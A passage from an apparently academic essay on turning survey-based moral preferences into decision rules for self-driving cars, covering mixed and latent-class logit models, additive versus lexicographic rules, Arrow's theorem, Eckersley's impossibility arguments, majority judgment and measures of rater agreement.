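### What one set of weights hides

The multinomial logit model gives all 87 participants the same coefficients and treats differences between their choices as random. Suppose 60 per cent of people give lawful driving a coefficient of 3 and the other 40 per cent give it 0. If two actions differ only in legality, about 95 per cent of the first group and half of the second choose the lawful one, or 77 per cent overall. A single coefficient of about 1.2 fits this result, but it is too low for the first group and too high for the second.

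A mixed logit model lets the coefficients vary from person to person. The analyst assumes a shape for their distribution, such as a bell curve, and estimates its mean and spread:

P(a person's choices) = ∫ [product of P(each choice, given β)] f(β) dβ

The product in brackets is the probability of a person's whole series of choices if that person had coefficients β. The integral averages this probability over f(β), the distribution of coefficients in the population. A latent-class model replaces the continuous distribution with a few groups, each with its own coefficients, and estimates the size of each group. In the invented example, it could recover the 60 per cent of people who care about the law and the 40 per cent who don't.

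Habla and colleagues fitted both a simple logit and a mixed logit to the same choices, so their results show what the simple model misses. They surveyed 1,317 people, a representative sample of the Swedish population, about a scenario in which a rock falls in front of a self-driving car carrying one to five people. The car can continue and kill its passengers, or swerve and kill one to five pedestrians on a crossing. Each respondent made ten choices in one of three versions. In the control version, everyone was an adult of the same age and nobody was to blame. The second version made the pedestrians jaywalkers, and the third made them children.

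Dividing the coefficient for a pedestrian's death by the coefficient for a passenger's death gives the number of passengers the average respondent would sacrifice to save one more pedestrian. The last column shows the mixed model's estimate of the share of people who would lean towards swerving if they ignored how many people would die.

| Version | Simple logit | Mixed logit | Lean towards swerving |
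|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.94 | 1.05 | 23% |
| Jaywalking pedestrians | 0.84 | 0.86 | 39% |
| Child pedestrians | 1.06 | 1.45 | 11% |

The two models give similar averages in the first two versions. In the version with child pedestrians, a child's life is worth barely more than an adult passenger's under the simple model, but almost 50% more under the mixed model. Pooling people can therefore distort the average trade-off as well as hide disagreement about it. The mixed model's ratio depends partly on the distribution that Habla and colleagues assumed, but that model also fits far better, with a log-likelihood of −1,024 in the control version, compared with −2,079 for the simple model.

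The simple model also made people's choices look more random than they were. In the control version, each passenger's death has a coefficient of −0.40 in the simple model and −1.87 in the mixed one. Most respondents preferred the car to continue. More than half sacrificed the passengers in all ten choices, while 8 per cent swerved in every one. Both groups are consistent, but a model with one set of weights treats part of the disagreement between them as noise. The same effect may have shrunk the coefficients in the Utrecht study, including the one that implies 24 per cent of people would choose a death over an otherwise identical severe injury.

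Opposing preferences can also cancel out, leaving an average effect close to zero. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?*, fitted a mixed logit to choices between automated vehicles by 1,032 people in South Korea. A lower accident rate and liability for the manufacturer or software developer made a car more appealing, but whether it protected its driver or pedestrians had no significant effect overall. However, men, city dwellers and people on lower incomes were more likely to prefer cars that protect the driver. These preferences concern which car people would accept as consumers, which can differ from their views about what all cars should do.

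Gros and colleagues chose the simpler model because mixed logit needs more data, and they recommend mixed and latent-class models for later work. Their data are public, so other researchers could already look for groups among the 87 participants. But a more flexible model would have even more unknowns to estimate from the same 12 critical choice sets. A new experiment would need more people and more choice sets, including some with a choice between a minor injury and a severe one.

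If such an experiment found distinct groups, its designers could keep the groups' weights separate rather than average them into one set. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don’t Know*, use a latent-class choice model to represent moral uncertainty in an AI system. With that approach, a car could treat the views that the law matters a great deal and that it doesn't matter at all as separate possibilities, each with its own probability, whereas the pooled model would give the law a single coefficient of 1.2.

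## Combining the attributes into one decision rule

Once each attribute has coefficients, a car needs a rule for turning them into a choice. A lexicographic rule chooses by the most important attribute and uses the others only to break ties. With an additive rule, such as the weighted sum described earlier, several small advantages can outweigh one large disadvantage. The goal function that Gros and colleagues built from their choice experiment uses both kinds of rule.

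### The two-stage function

Gros and colleagues sort manoeuvres into the same two harm groups as their choice sets: non-critical (at most a minor injury) and critical (severe injury or death). The function then chooses between two manoeuvres as follows:

1. If they belong to different harm groups, the car takes the non-critical one.
2. If both are non-critical, the car adds up the non-critical coefficients for each and takes the higher total.
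3. If both are critical, the car does the same with the critical coefficients.

Suppose the cyclist in the narrow street is 30 years old and partly responsible for the fall. Braking in the lane is lawful but would cause a minor injury and low distress. Mounting the kerb would hurt nobody but would count as a severe traffic violation. Both manoeuvres are non-critical, so the totals decide:

| Attribute | Brake in lane | Mount the kerb |
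|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | −0.03 | 1.09 |
| Psychological harm | −0.19 | 0.02 |
| Moral responsibility | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| Fair innings | −0.63 | −0.63 |
| Legality | 0.02 | −0.99 |
| Environmental harm | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| Total | −1.51 | −1.19 |

The car mounts the kerb. If doing so would cause moderate distress, the total for that option falls to −1.74 and the car brakes in its lane instead. But if braking would injure the cyclist severely, braking counts as critical and the totals no longer matter. The car then mounts the kerb however much distress this causes.

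Because severe injury and death both belong to the critical group, other attributes can outweigh the difference between them, whereas nothing can outweigh the difference between a minor injury and a severe one. This is why the car in the bus-lane example chose a lawful action that would cause a death over one that would cause a severe injury. Better coefficients might prevent that choice, but the structure would still allow others like it. The levels of physical harm also don't depend on how many people are hurt. The function would therefore rank minor injuries to twenty people as better than one severe injury, and it gives two deaths the same score as one.

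There is little evidence for putting the harm groups first. No task in the experiment offered a choice between a critical and a non-critical outcome. The researchers took the rule from their ten-person pilot, in which physical harm dominated the other attributes. All participants in the main experiment said that a car should always take physical harm into account, but this doesn't mean that physical harm should always decide the outcome. Some participants described letting a person over 80 die rather than leaving a child with lifelong post-traumatic stress. If the child's physical injury were minor, the function would always rank the child's trauma as better than the older person's death.

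In the non-critical model, the five attributes other than physical harm can change a manoeuvre's total by at most 4.89. If the step from minor to severe injury were worth more than 4.89, an additive rule with those coefficients would always avoid the severe injury, as the harm-group rule does. The researchers could have tested whether people value the step that highly by including a few tasks in which the more harmful option was better in every other respect.

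### What adding up assumes

An additive score is suitable only if the attributes don't overlap, because otherwise the same consideration counts twice. The trade-off between any two attributes must also stay the same regardless of the levels of the others, a condition that decision analysts call preferential independence.

Many participants told the researchers that moral responsibility mattered less when the victim was a child, which conflicts with that condition. Suppose a car must severely injure either a child who is fully responsible for the danger or a person over 80 who has no responsibility, and everything else is equal. The critical coefficients give −1.30 for hitting the child and −1.89 for hitting the older person, so the car hits the child. If the function instead applied the coefficient for no responsibility to the child, the child's total would fall to −3.19 and the car would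 hit the older person. The non-critical coefficients produce the same reversal.

Analysts usually handle such cases with interaction terms, which are extra coefficients for particular combinations of levels. Responsibility and age have four levels each, so their interaction alone needs nine more coefficients. Gros and colleagues did not analyse interactions but suggest doing so in later work. Their 12 critical choice sets were already too few for the coefficients in their model without interactions.

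In the non-critical model, a manoeuvre that affects a child scores 0.51 less than one that affects a 60-year-old, even if neither person suffers any injury or distress. People may well want a car to leave more room for a child, presumably because it might hurt the child, but the level "no harm" excludes that risk. If the rule multiplied harm by an age factor, age would have no influence when nobody is harmed.

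Age can also enter the function through several attributes. It sets the level of fair innings, it affects predicted physical harm because the same impact injures an older person more badly, and it affects how much responsibility people assign to a child. Frailty and a short life so far are different reasons to protect someone, so including both isn't necessarily double counting. It is double counting if participants penalised hitting a child partly because children are easily hurt, and the car then adds that again when it predicts the injury. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, warn that age can influence both how badly a crash would hurt someone and how strongly the public wants to protect them. They advise researchers to consider which of these a survey is measuring.

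They also discuss an example from the engineer Noah Goodall, in which a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one wears a helmet. A car that minimises harm hits the rider with the helmet, which gives riders a reason not to wear one, but if the car gives enough weight to responsibility, it hits the rider without a helmet and so appears to punish that rider for breaking the law. The helmet counts both for and against hitting its wearer, and the weights on harm and responsibility determine which effect is larger.

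Aliman and Kester partly anticipated the problem of overlap. Their formula groups correlated parameters into clusters, gives each cluster a single score, and puts each independent factor in its own cluster. But correlation is a poor guide to whether factors interact. Age and responsibility might be almost uncorrelated in real crashes, and people could still excuse children. Putting the two in one cluster would solve this, although people might then have to judge all 16 combinations of their levels. The formula still adds the clusters together, which assumes that they don't interact.

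### When the attributes disagree about the order

A car could try to avoid weights by using only the order in which each attribute ranks the manoeuvres. Suppose someone has pushed the cyclist into the road, and the car has three options. X is to mount the kerb and brush against a pedestrian who is partly responsible for being in the way. Y is to brake in the lane and hit the cyclist. Z is to cross the centre line and hit an oncoming car whose driver is speeding.

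| Place | Harm | Legality | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | X | Y | Z |
| Middle | Y | Z | X |
| Worst | Z | X | Y |

If each attribute has one vote, manoeuvre X beats Y on harm and responsibility, Y beats Z on harm and legality, and Z beats X on legality and responsibility. This is a majority cycle, so whichever manoeuvre the car takes, another beats it on two of the three attributes.

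Arrow's theorem, applied to attributes instead of voters, implies that replacing majority voting with another method won't solve the problem. *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (Okasha, 2011) applies the theorem in this way to the choice between scientific theories. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn had argued that scientists judge theories by their accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that there are many acceptable ways to weigh these criteria but no single correct one. Okasha treats each criterion as a voter that ranks the theories. If Arrow's conditions are reasonable for criteria, there is no acceptable rule for choosing among three or more theories, because no rule can satisfy all the conditions.

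One way out is to drop the condition that no single criterion may always decide. The result is a lexicographic rule, which social choice theorists call a serial dictatorship. Okasha objects that scientists would have to agree on the order in which the remaining criteria break ties. He adds that data contain random error, so a theory that fits them slightly better may only be fitting the error.

The harm-group rule is a dictatorship of this kind. It doesn't need an agreed order for breaking ties, because the additive score breaks them. But error is a serious problem for a car, which predicts injuries from uncertain estimates of speed, distance and point of impact. A small error can move a manoeuvre from one harm group to the other, and that change overrides every other attribute.

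Okasha prefers the economist Amartya Sen's solution, which is to give the rule more information than rankings contain. Scores that show the size of differences within each criterion are not enough, because the rule must also compare scores across criteria. We can know that X reduces harm twice as much as Y without knowing whether that reduction is worth a traffic offence.

The additive part of the goal function takes this way out. Its coefficients put every attribute on a common scale, so the totals can't form a cycle. With invented scores that keep the rankings above, the three manoeuvres compare as follows:

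| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Legality | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Responsibility | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Total with equal weights | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Total with 0.6 for harm and 0.2 for each of the others | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.38 |

The car brakes in its lane if the attributes have equal weights, but mounts the kerb if harm has a weight of 0.6. Okasha reaches a similar result for choosing between scientific theories. Making scores comparable across criteria avoids Arrow's theorem but leaves many acceptable rules, which is the problem Kuhn raised. For the car, the weights have to come from people's choices, because ratings of each attribute's relevance don't show how much of one attribute people would trade for another.

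In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, a reply to Okasha with the same main title, Stegenga doubts that the extra information is a convincing solution for scientific theories. Okasha concedes that it sounds odd to say one theory's gain in simplicity exceeds another's gain in accuracy. Comparing an injury with a traffic offence sounds less odd, and participants in the choice experiment did it repeatedly.

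Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, questions whether Arrow's theorem applies to criteria. The theorem assumes that the rule must handle every possible set of rankings. This makes sense for voters, who can rank candidates in any order, but a theory's simplicity is fixed, so the criterion of simplicity always ranks the same theories in the same order. The same is true of manoeuvres described by their attribute levels, since a minor injury always ranks as better than a death on physical harm.

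The difficulty remains despite Morreau's objection. He points out that other versions of the theorem need only a "rich" set of rankings, and that even his simplified model of science contains such sets. Six attributes with four levels each allow 4,096 outcomes, so traffic probably offers enough variety too.

Okasha has since replied to both critics. Boyer Kassem (2026), in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, uses grades instead of rankings. If all the attributes shared one set of grades, a car could compare them without knowing the distances between grades. The levels in the choice experiment can't serve as shared grades, because level 4 means death for physical harm but running a red light for legality.

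### Choosing between risks

Real manoeuvres have uncertain outcomes, and a ranking of outcomes isn't enough to choose between risks. Suppose one manoeuvre will certainly cause a minor injury, while another has a 10 per cent chance of killing someone and otherwise hurts nobody. Suppose also that an outcome with no injury scores 0 and a minor injury scores −2. If death scores −10, the risky manoeuvre has an expected score of 0.1 × −10 = −1, which is better than −2. If death scores −100, the expected score is −10, which is worse. Both scales rank the three outcomes in the same order but lead to opposite choices. The choice changes when death scores −20, so the decision rule has to specify whether a death is more or less than ten times as bad as a minor injury.

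The two-stage function doesn't contain that number, and it can't be derived from the coefficients for minor injury and death because they come from separate models. The harm-group rule can't replace it either. Almost all driving would be critical if any chance of death made a manoeuvre critical, so someone would have to choose a threshold. With a threshold of 5 per cent, the car would choose a manoeuvre with a 4.9 per cent chance of killing someone over one with a 5.1 per cent chance, whatever their other attributes, because only the second would be critical.

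Gros and colleagues expect the car to use thresholds for the probability and severity of harm, and they acknowledge that mistakes near a threshold could cause ethically inconsistent results. Some participants asked for information about uncertainty, and the researchers reply that the car would already have accounted for it when estimating the attributes. But none of the four levels of physical harm matches a 10 per cent chance of death, which "no harm" would ignore and "death" would exaggerate.

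A German survey suggests that people weigh probability against severity. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, showed each participant an automated car travelling between two other road users and let them move it sideways in 99 small steps. Moving closer to one vehicle made a collision with it more likely, and the middle position gave the lowest overall chance of a crash. Participants had to assume that any crash would kill everyone in both vehicles involved. The researchers varied the number of people in each of the other vehicles from one to five, and sometimes replaced one vehicle with a cyclist.

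With one person on each side, participants put the car almost exactly in the middle. When the numbers differed, they tended to move it towards the vehicle with fewer people, accepting a higher chance of a crash to reduce the chance of a worse one. They moved it only about two of the 99 steps for each one-point rise in the ratio of people on the two sides. Participants who imagined themselves inside the automated car did much the same, although moving away from the middle increased their own risk of dying. Krügel and Uhl contrast this with earlier findings that people prefer to ride in cars that protect them above all else, but they asked participants where the car should drive, not which car they would buy.

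The goal function could not reproduce these choices. Every position carried some risk of death, so the harm groups would not distinguish between them, and the function has no attribute for the number of people at risk. The survey doesn't provide the missing weights either, because Krügel and Uhl described the chance of a crash only as very small. They recruited 4,104 people to represent the German population but kept only the 1,807 who answered both comprehension questions correctly, which made the sample less representative. Those who found the task confusing may have different views about risk.

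### Claims in place of attributes

Ethical Valence Theory, which Evans and colleagues developed in France, gives each person around the car a claim to safety that is stronger when the injury they face is worse. Each person also has a valence, a rank based on how strongly the public wants to protect someone like them. One illustrative ranking puts young pedestrians first, old pedestrians second and adult car passengers last. Legal bans on using age could rule out such a ranking.

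A "moral profile" determines how the car combines the two. Under risk-averse altruism, the car protects the person with the highest valence unless this puts its own passengers at severe risk. Under threshold egoism, it protects its passengers unless someone with a higher valence faces a severe risk. Both are lexicographic rules with a cut-off. Evans and colleagues estimate harm by multiplying each person's change of speed in the crash by a factor for vulnerability. They call the risk severe if the change of speed exceeds a limit, such as 6.94 metres per second for a pedestrian. They also allow for imprecise steering by assuming that a manoeuvre goes as planned 80 or 90 per cent of the time and otherwise takes the car onto a neighbouring path.

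In the worked example, the automated car must hit an oncoming car, a pedestrian or a wall. The pedestrian has the highest valence and the automated car's passengers have the lowest.

| Speed of the automated car | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, all three collisions exceed the limit for severe risk. The altruistic car therefore switches to protecting its passengers and the egoistic car switches to protecting the others, the opposite of what their names suggest. A car with an additive rule might also change its choice as the speed rose, but only because the harms on each side had changed in size, not because one of them had passed a limit.

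The theory is meant to prevent many small claims from adding up to outweigh one serious claim. But numbers still matter when the car compares groups, because it favors the group with more high-ranking members. Participants in the German survey also gave larger groups more protection, so a rule that never added claims together would conflict with their answers.

*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) turns the valence into a weight that multiplies the penalty for getting close to a road user or hitting them, in ordinary driving as well as emergencies. Setting the weights takes more than ranking road users, because someone has to decide how much larger the penalty should be for endangering a child than for endangering an adult. The 2023 version proposes to set the weights using specially selected dilemmas, so the theory now needs the same kind of evidence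 about trade-offs as the goal function.

The later version also includes a rule, based on the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice, for unavoidable collisions. The car must obey the traffic code and not endanger people who had no part in creating the danger. Within those limits, it reduces the largest expected harm to anyone, as long as this doesn't push the harm to others above a danger threshold. Under this rule, the car in the narrow street would stay off the pavement no matter how badly it would injure the cyclist.

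### Whether one objective can satisfy every principle

All these rules give the car a definite answer. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should sometimes have none. Eckersley thinks Arrow's theorem may not be the obstacle, because an AI system might be able to compare different people's preferences. The argument relies instead on proofs from population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares possible populations of different sizes. One of them, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, starts with a population of very happy people and applies four principles:

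1. Making these people happier still, and adding many others whose lives are barely worth living, doesn't make things worse.
2. If the added group is large enough, it is at least as good for everyone to have the same welfare, at a level slightly above that of the added group.
3. Raising everyone's welfare a little from there makes things better.
4. Some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population whose lives are all barely worth living.

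The first three principles together imply that a huge population in which every life is barely worth living is better than the happy population. The fourth implies that it isn't better, if the proof starts from the happy population that this principle describes. No ranking can therefore satisfy all four. A function that gives every population a score always produces a ranking, so it can't satisfy all four either, even if it is trained on human feedback.

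Cars don't choose between populations, and Eckersley thinks dilemmas for self-driving cars have received too much attention. But he expects similar conflicts between almost any competing goals, such as welfare, freedom and fairness. This is a conjecture, and neither he nor Gros and colleagues have shown such conflicts among the principles people apply to traffic.

Eckersley instead proposes an objective that is sometimes uncertain. It could leave some pairs of options unranked. In a cycle, it would have to leave at least two pairs unranked, because if only one were, the other comparisons would imply its ranking. Alternatively, the objective could assign probabilities to different rankings. In a cycle of n comparisons, at least one comparison must then have a chance of 1/n or more of being violated. For example, suppose majorities prefer manoeuvre X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. A car could give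 a probability of one third to each of the rankings XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Each ranking violates one of the three majority preferences, so each preference has a one in three chance of being violated.

An uncertain system still has to choose what to do. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for a clearly better option. Few of these suit a car about to crash, because doing nothing also harms people and nobody has time to answer a question. A random choice is possible, but respondents to the campus survey rated a lottery low on average.

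Aliman and Kester agree with Eckersley that giving an AI system a function that scores only outcomes would be dangerous, but they argue that the impossibility proofs don't apply to augmented utilitarianism, because it scores whole transitions. They illustrate this with a small, very happy population and a vast one whose lives are barely worth living. Most people today would prefer the happy population. But someone already living in the vast one might find a policy that led to the happy population repugnant, because most people would have to die out or be killed along the way. The ranking depends on the starting point, so judgements made from different starting points need not form a cycle.

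This is a reasonable reply to the proofs about populations, which compare end states regardless of how they were reached. It is less helpful for a car choosing a manoeuvre, because all the available manoeuvres start from the same situation. A function that gives each manoeuvre a number ranks them in order. If people judged manoeuvre A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, the function would have to contradict at least one of the judgements it was supposed to represent.

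## Combining the ratings of different people

Different people's rankings can form a cycle even if each person's own ranking is perfectly consistent. Suppose three equally large groups rank three attributes by their relevance to the car's decision:

| | Most relevant | Second | Least relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Physical harm | Legality | Responsibility |
| Group 2 | Legality | Responsibility | Physical harm |
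| Group 3 | Responsibility | Physical harm | Legality |

Two-thirds of these people put physical harm above legality, two-thirds put legality above responsibility, and two-thirds put responsibility above physical harm. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of majority cycle in 1785.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, cycles would be probable in a large population if every combination of rankings were equally likely, but even small systematic departures from that can make them much rarer. Respondents to the campus survey mostly gave physical harm a high rating, so any cycle among them would probably involve lower-rated attributes, though it's impossible to tell from the published averages whether there was one.

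### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether some rule other than majority voting could reliably turn people's rankings into one public ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions, which for attributes amount to this:

1. The rule works whatever rankings people submit.
2. It produces a ranking, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
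3. If everyone ranks physical harm above legality, the public ranking does too.
4. The public order of physical harm and legality depends only on how people order those two, and not on where they put arrival time.
5. There is no dictator, meaning one person whose preferences the public ranking always follows, whatever everyone else prefers.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions if there are three or more attributes to rank. A legislature that asked people to rank ten attributes would therefore have no dependable way to combine their answers into a public ranking, however many people it asked.

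One proof uses the table above. A group is decisive if the public ranking follows it whenever all its members rank one attribute above another. The whole population is decisive by condition 3. Any decisive group of two or more people can be split into Groups 1 and 2, with everyone else in Group 3. Groups 1 and 2 both rank legality above responsibility, so the public ranking must too. If it also puts legality above physical harm, only Group 2 wanted that. If it doesn't, physical harm is at least level with legality and therefore above responsibility, which only Group 1 wanted. Either way, a smaller group has overruled everyone else on one pair of attributes.

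That group must then be decisive on every pair. Suppose Group 1 prevailed in ranking physical harm above responsibility. Suppose also that its members rank physical harm first, responsibility second and legality third, while everyone else ranks responsibility first. The public ranking still puts physical harm above responsibility, by condition 4, and it puts responsibility above legality because everyone agrees on that. It therefore puts physical harm above legality, however the other people order those two. Similar steps prove the same for the remaining pairs. Repeatedly splitting the decisive group eventually leaves one person, who is a dictator.

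*From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2024) makes the link with Condorcet more direct. For any rule without a dictator, its procedure finds a set of rankings that produces a contradiction.

A rule can avoid the contradiction if people's rankings are similar enough. For example, each person may have a favourite tax rate and like other rates less the further they are from it. Majority voting among an odd number of such people never produces a cycle. Physical harm, legality and age don't lie along a single line as tax rates do.

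Another option is to drop condition 4, as the Borda count does. It gives points for each place in a ranking, such as 4, 3, 2 and 1 for four attributes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example with three voters that works equally well for attributes. One person ranks fair innings first, then legality, arrival time and social utility. The other two rank legality first and fair innings second, with the rest unchanged. Legality gets 11 points and fair innings 10. If the first person moves legality to the bottom, legality gets only 9 points and fair innings comes first, although all three people still order those two attributes as before.

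### What ratings add

Arrow's theorem is about rankings, but the campus survey collected ratings, which also show whether a preference is narrow or strong. Arrow left such information out because he thought adding one person's utility to another's "seems to make no sense". In a 2012 interview, he said that having voters call candidates good or bad was a possibility "which is not included in my theorem".

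Ratings avoid the theorem only if one person's answers are comparable with another's in some way. Amartya Sen worked out which kinds of comparability help. His approach extends the recoding test from one scale to many by requiring that the public ranking stay the same when a change to people's scales carries no information. The table applies his categories to relevance ratings.

| What the ratings tell us | Changes that must not matter | Rules that pass |
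|---|---|---|
| Each person's order | Stretching each person's scale separately | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
| Differences within each person's answers | Multiplying and shifting each scale separately | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
| Positions on one shared ordinal scale | Stretching all the scales in the same way | Medians, or the lowest rating anyone gives |
| Differences in a shared unit | Multiplying all the scales by the same number, and shifting each separately | Means and sums |
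| Which side of a shared zero each answer is on | Stretching each scale separately around that zero | Counting people |

As the second row shows, knowing that harm matters twice as much as legality to one person, and half as much to another, doesn't help us combine their ratings unless we can also compare one person's ratings with the other's.

The last row may suit relevance ratings, because the bottom of the scale has a label, "not at all". If respondents all mean the same thing by it, a legislator can count how many consider an attribute irrelevant, even if they use the other four categories differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes such counting rules as less compelling than the alternatives, and a count would not distinguish a 2 from a 5.

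### Five raters and three winners

The choice of rule can decide the result. Suppose five people rate three attributes, a, b and c:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Rater 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rater 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rater 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Rater 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Mean | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Median | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The mean gives the ranking abc and the median gives bca. Majority voting between pairs gives cab, because c beats each of the others by three raters to two, and a beats b by two to one with two ties. A pairwise vote among these three rankings would produce no winner, because a would beat b, b would beat c and c would beat a.

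Recoding everyone's answers in the table in the same way can reorder the means but not the medians. For example, if a 3 counts as 4 and a 4 as 4.5, b overtakes a on the mean, by 2.8 to 2.6.

Suppose instead that raters 2 and 3 rarely give high numbers, so that their 2 means what rater 1 means by a 4. Replacing their 2s with 4s doesn't change anyone's ranking, but c now comes first by both the median (4) and the mean (2.8). If we can't tell whether people's scales differ in this way, we can't rely on either result.

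The order of the medians can change when some people rate every attribute higher by the same amount, so medians are not simply the safer choice. If raters 2 and 3 had given every attribute two points more, the means would have risen to 3.4, 3.0 and 2.8, in the same order as before. The medians would have become 3, 3 and 4, which puts c first instead of b. Comparing medians assumes that people mean the same thing by a 3, while comparing means assumes that a one-point difference counts equally for everyone.

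When Gros and colleagues average relevance ratings across respondents, they therefore make a substantive assumption about how those people's concerns compare. They could instead defend averaging as a rule of fairness, like one person, one vote, that gives everyone the same four-point range. But under that rule, someone who thinks the attributes matter about equally can still rate them from 1 to 5 and have as much influence as someone with strong convictions.

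Eckersley's hope that AI systems can escape Arrow's theorem by comparing people's preferences depends on the same assumption. A computer can add up any set of ratings, but it needs evidence or a decision about what a point on each person's scale is worth. Arrow's theorem also does not depend on whether people answer honestly, although Eckersley traces it to the need to give them a reason to do so.

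### Majority judgment

Means are not the only way to use ratings. Balinski and Laraki (2007), in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, proposed a voting method based on medians, called majority judgment. Voters grade each candidate in words, and the candidate with the highest median grade wins. To break a tie, the counter removes one median grade from each tied candidate and compares the new medians, repeating this until they differ. (With an even number of grades, the lower of the two middle ones counts as the median.)

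Laraki suggests grades such as excellent, very good, good, acceptable, poor and inadequate. Balinski and Laraki argue in *Majority Judgment* that the method avoids Condorcet's and Arrow's paradoxes, encourages honest answers and resists manipulation. They cite evidence from national elections, wine tasting and figure skating. Boyer Kassem would use the method twice when scientists choose between theories, first to combine each scientist's grades on different criteria and then to combine the resulting grades across scientists.

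The main attraction of Balinski and Laraki's method for relevance ratings is that it does not assume equal steps between the answers. The survey would need some changes, because it labels only the ends of its scale, and Balinski and Laraki require voters to share a "common language" of grades.

Critics doubt that voters share a common understanding of the grades. Morreau's *Grading in Groups* shows that if people's thresholds for awarding a grade may differ, a version of Arrow's theorem can apply again, and the combined grades may not reliably track any collective opinion. *The wisdom of collective grading* notes that groups with diverse knowledge often understand the grades differently too. A legislature that consulted a wide range of people, as it presumably should, would therefore make this problem worse. Researchers can reduce the problem by having everyone rate a few identical cases,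 such as a one-second delay on an empty road, and adjusting for differences in their answers.

Majority judgment can also fail to rank a majority's favourite first. In the five-rater example, b comes first, although three of the five raters think c is more relevant. The ratings of a large minority can also have no effect on the result. If 51 per cent of people rate an attribute 1, its median is 1 even if the other 49 per cent rate it 5.

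A stranger defect of medians is that an attribute can fall behind when more people who favor it take part. Suppose three people rate attribute x at 1, 4 and 5, and all three rate attribute y at 3. The medians put x ahead by 4 to 3. Two more people then join, and both rate x at 2 and y at 1. The median for x falls to 2 while the median for y stays at 3, so y is now ahead, even though both new raters considered x more relevant. With means, x would have stayed ahead.

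### How far people agreed

Gros and colleagues measured the agreement in their choice experiment with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if people always give the same answer to the same question, and 0 if their answers agree no more often than answers drawn at random from the whole experiment. Gros and colleagues chose this measure because it allows for missing answers, and each participant saw only 24 of the 30 choice sets.

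The agreement score was 0.29, below the usual benchmarks of 0.67 for tentative conclusions and 0.80 for definitive ones. Gros and colleagues describe this as "fair to moderate" agreement, although on the scale they cite for this label, values between 0.21 and 0.40 are only fair.

If we leave aside the few refusals and assume that participants picked each of the two actions about half the time, two people would agree 50 per cent of the time by chance. An alpha of 0.29 then means that they agreed about 65 per cent of the time. Very different patterns could produce this figure. Every choice set might have split about 77 to 23, so that a goal function could follow a clear majority each time. Or participants might have been unanimous on 29 per cent of the sets and evenly divided on the rest, so that most sets had no majority to follow. The published data would show which pattern occurred, but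 alpha alone doesn't.

Gros and colleagues argue that the disagreement reflects real moral diversity, since participants passed attention checks and rarely refused to choose, and the model predicted their choices better than chance. They also think the benchmarks shouldn't count against the study, because people legitimately hold different moral values. This is reasonable, since the benchmarks come from content analysis, where coders apply the same instructions to a text and disagreement often means a coder has made a mistake.

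However, participants who paid attention did not necessarily have settled views. Some said they might answer differently if they saw the same scenario again. The questionnaire repeated at least one choice set to check consistency, but the paper doesn't report how often people gave the same answer twice.

The kidney studies give a rough idea of how much wavering could matter. On controversial pairs of patients, participants made their usual choice about 87 per cent of the time. Two people with identical views who wavered this much would agree about 77 per cent of the time, which gives an alpha of about 0.55. Wavering on that scale could explain some of the disagreement in the choice experiment but probably not all of it, so Gros and colleagues are likely to be right that much of the disagreement is real. They add that their participants were mostly students, and that nobody knows whether a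 more varied sample would agree less.

### What the average stands for

When many people estimate the weight of an ox, their average can be close to the truth because their errors partly cancel out. But if people disagree about how much a victim's age should matter, there may be no true value for their average to approach. A larger survey would then measure the average more precisely without making it a better answer.

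Gros and colleagues say that their function represents the "central tendency" of their sample, not universal ethical principles. A central tendency can still be a useful compromise. If people score the manoeuvres the same way and disagree only about the weights, a manoeuvre's total under the averaged weights is the average of the totals it gets under each person's weights. So the car will never choose a manoeuvre that everyone considers worse than another available one.

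Median weights don't offer this protection. Suppose three people each care about only one attribute, and each about a different one. Every attribute then has weights of 1, 0 and 0, so all the medians are zero and the goal function scores every manoeuvre the same, even if one is better in every respect.

But a compromise doesn't satisfy everyone. Someone who thinks a car should never consider age will object to any weight for age, however small. Gros and colleagues suggest dividing people into groups that agree more closely and building a function for each group. That would make the disagreement visible, but the car can carry out only one manoeuvre, so someone would still have to choose between the functions or combine them. The researchers acknowledge that the field has not settled whose preferences should count when people disagree.

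### Strategic answers

Respondents to the campus survey had little reason to exaggerate, because no car was going to act on their answers. They would have a reason if a legislature used the ratings to regulate cars. In critical scenarios, the average rating for moral responsibility was only 0.03 higher than for fair innings. One of the 100 respondents could have reversed that order by rating fair innings 5 and moral responsibility 1 instead of rating both 3.

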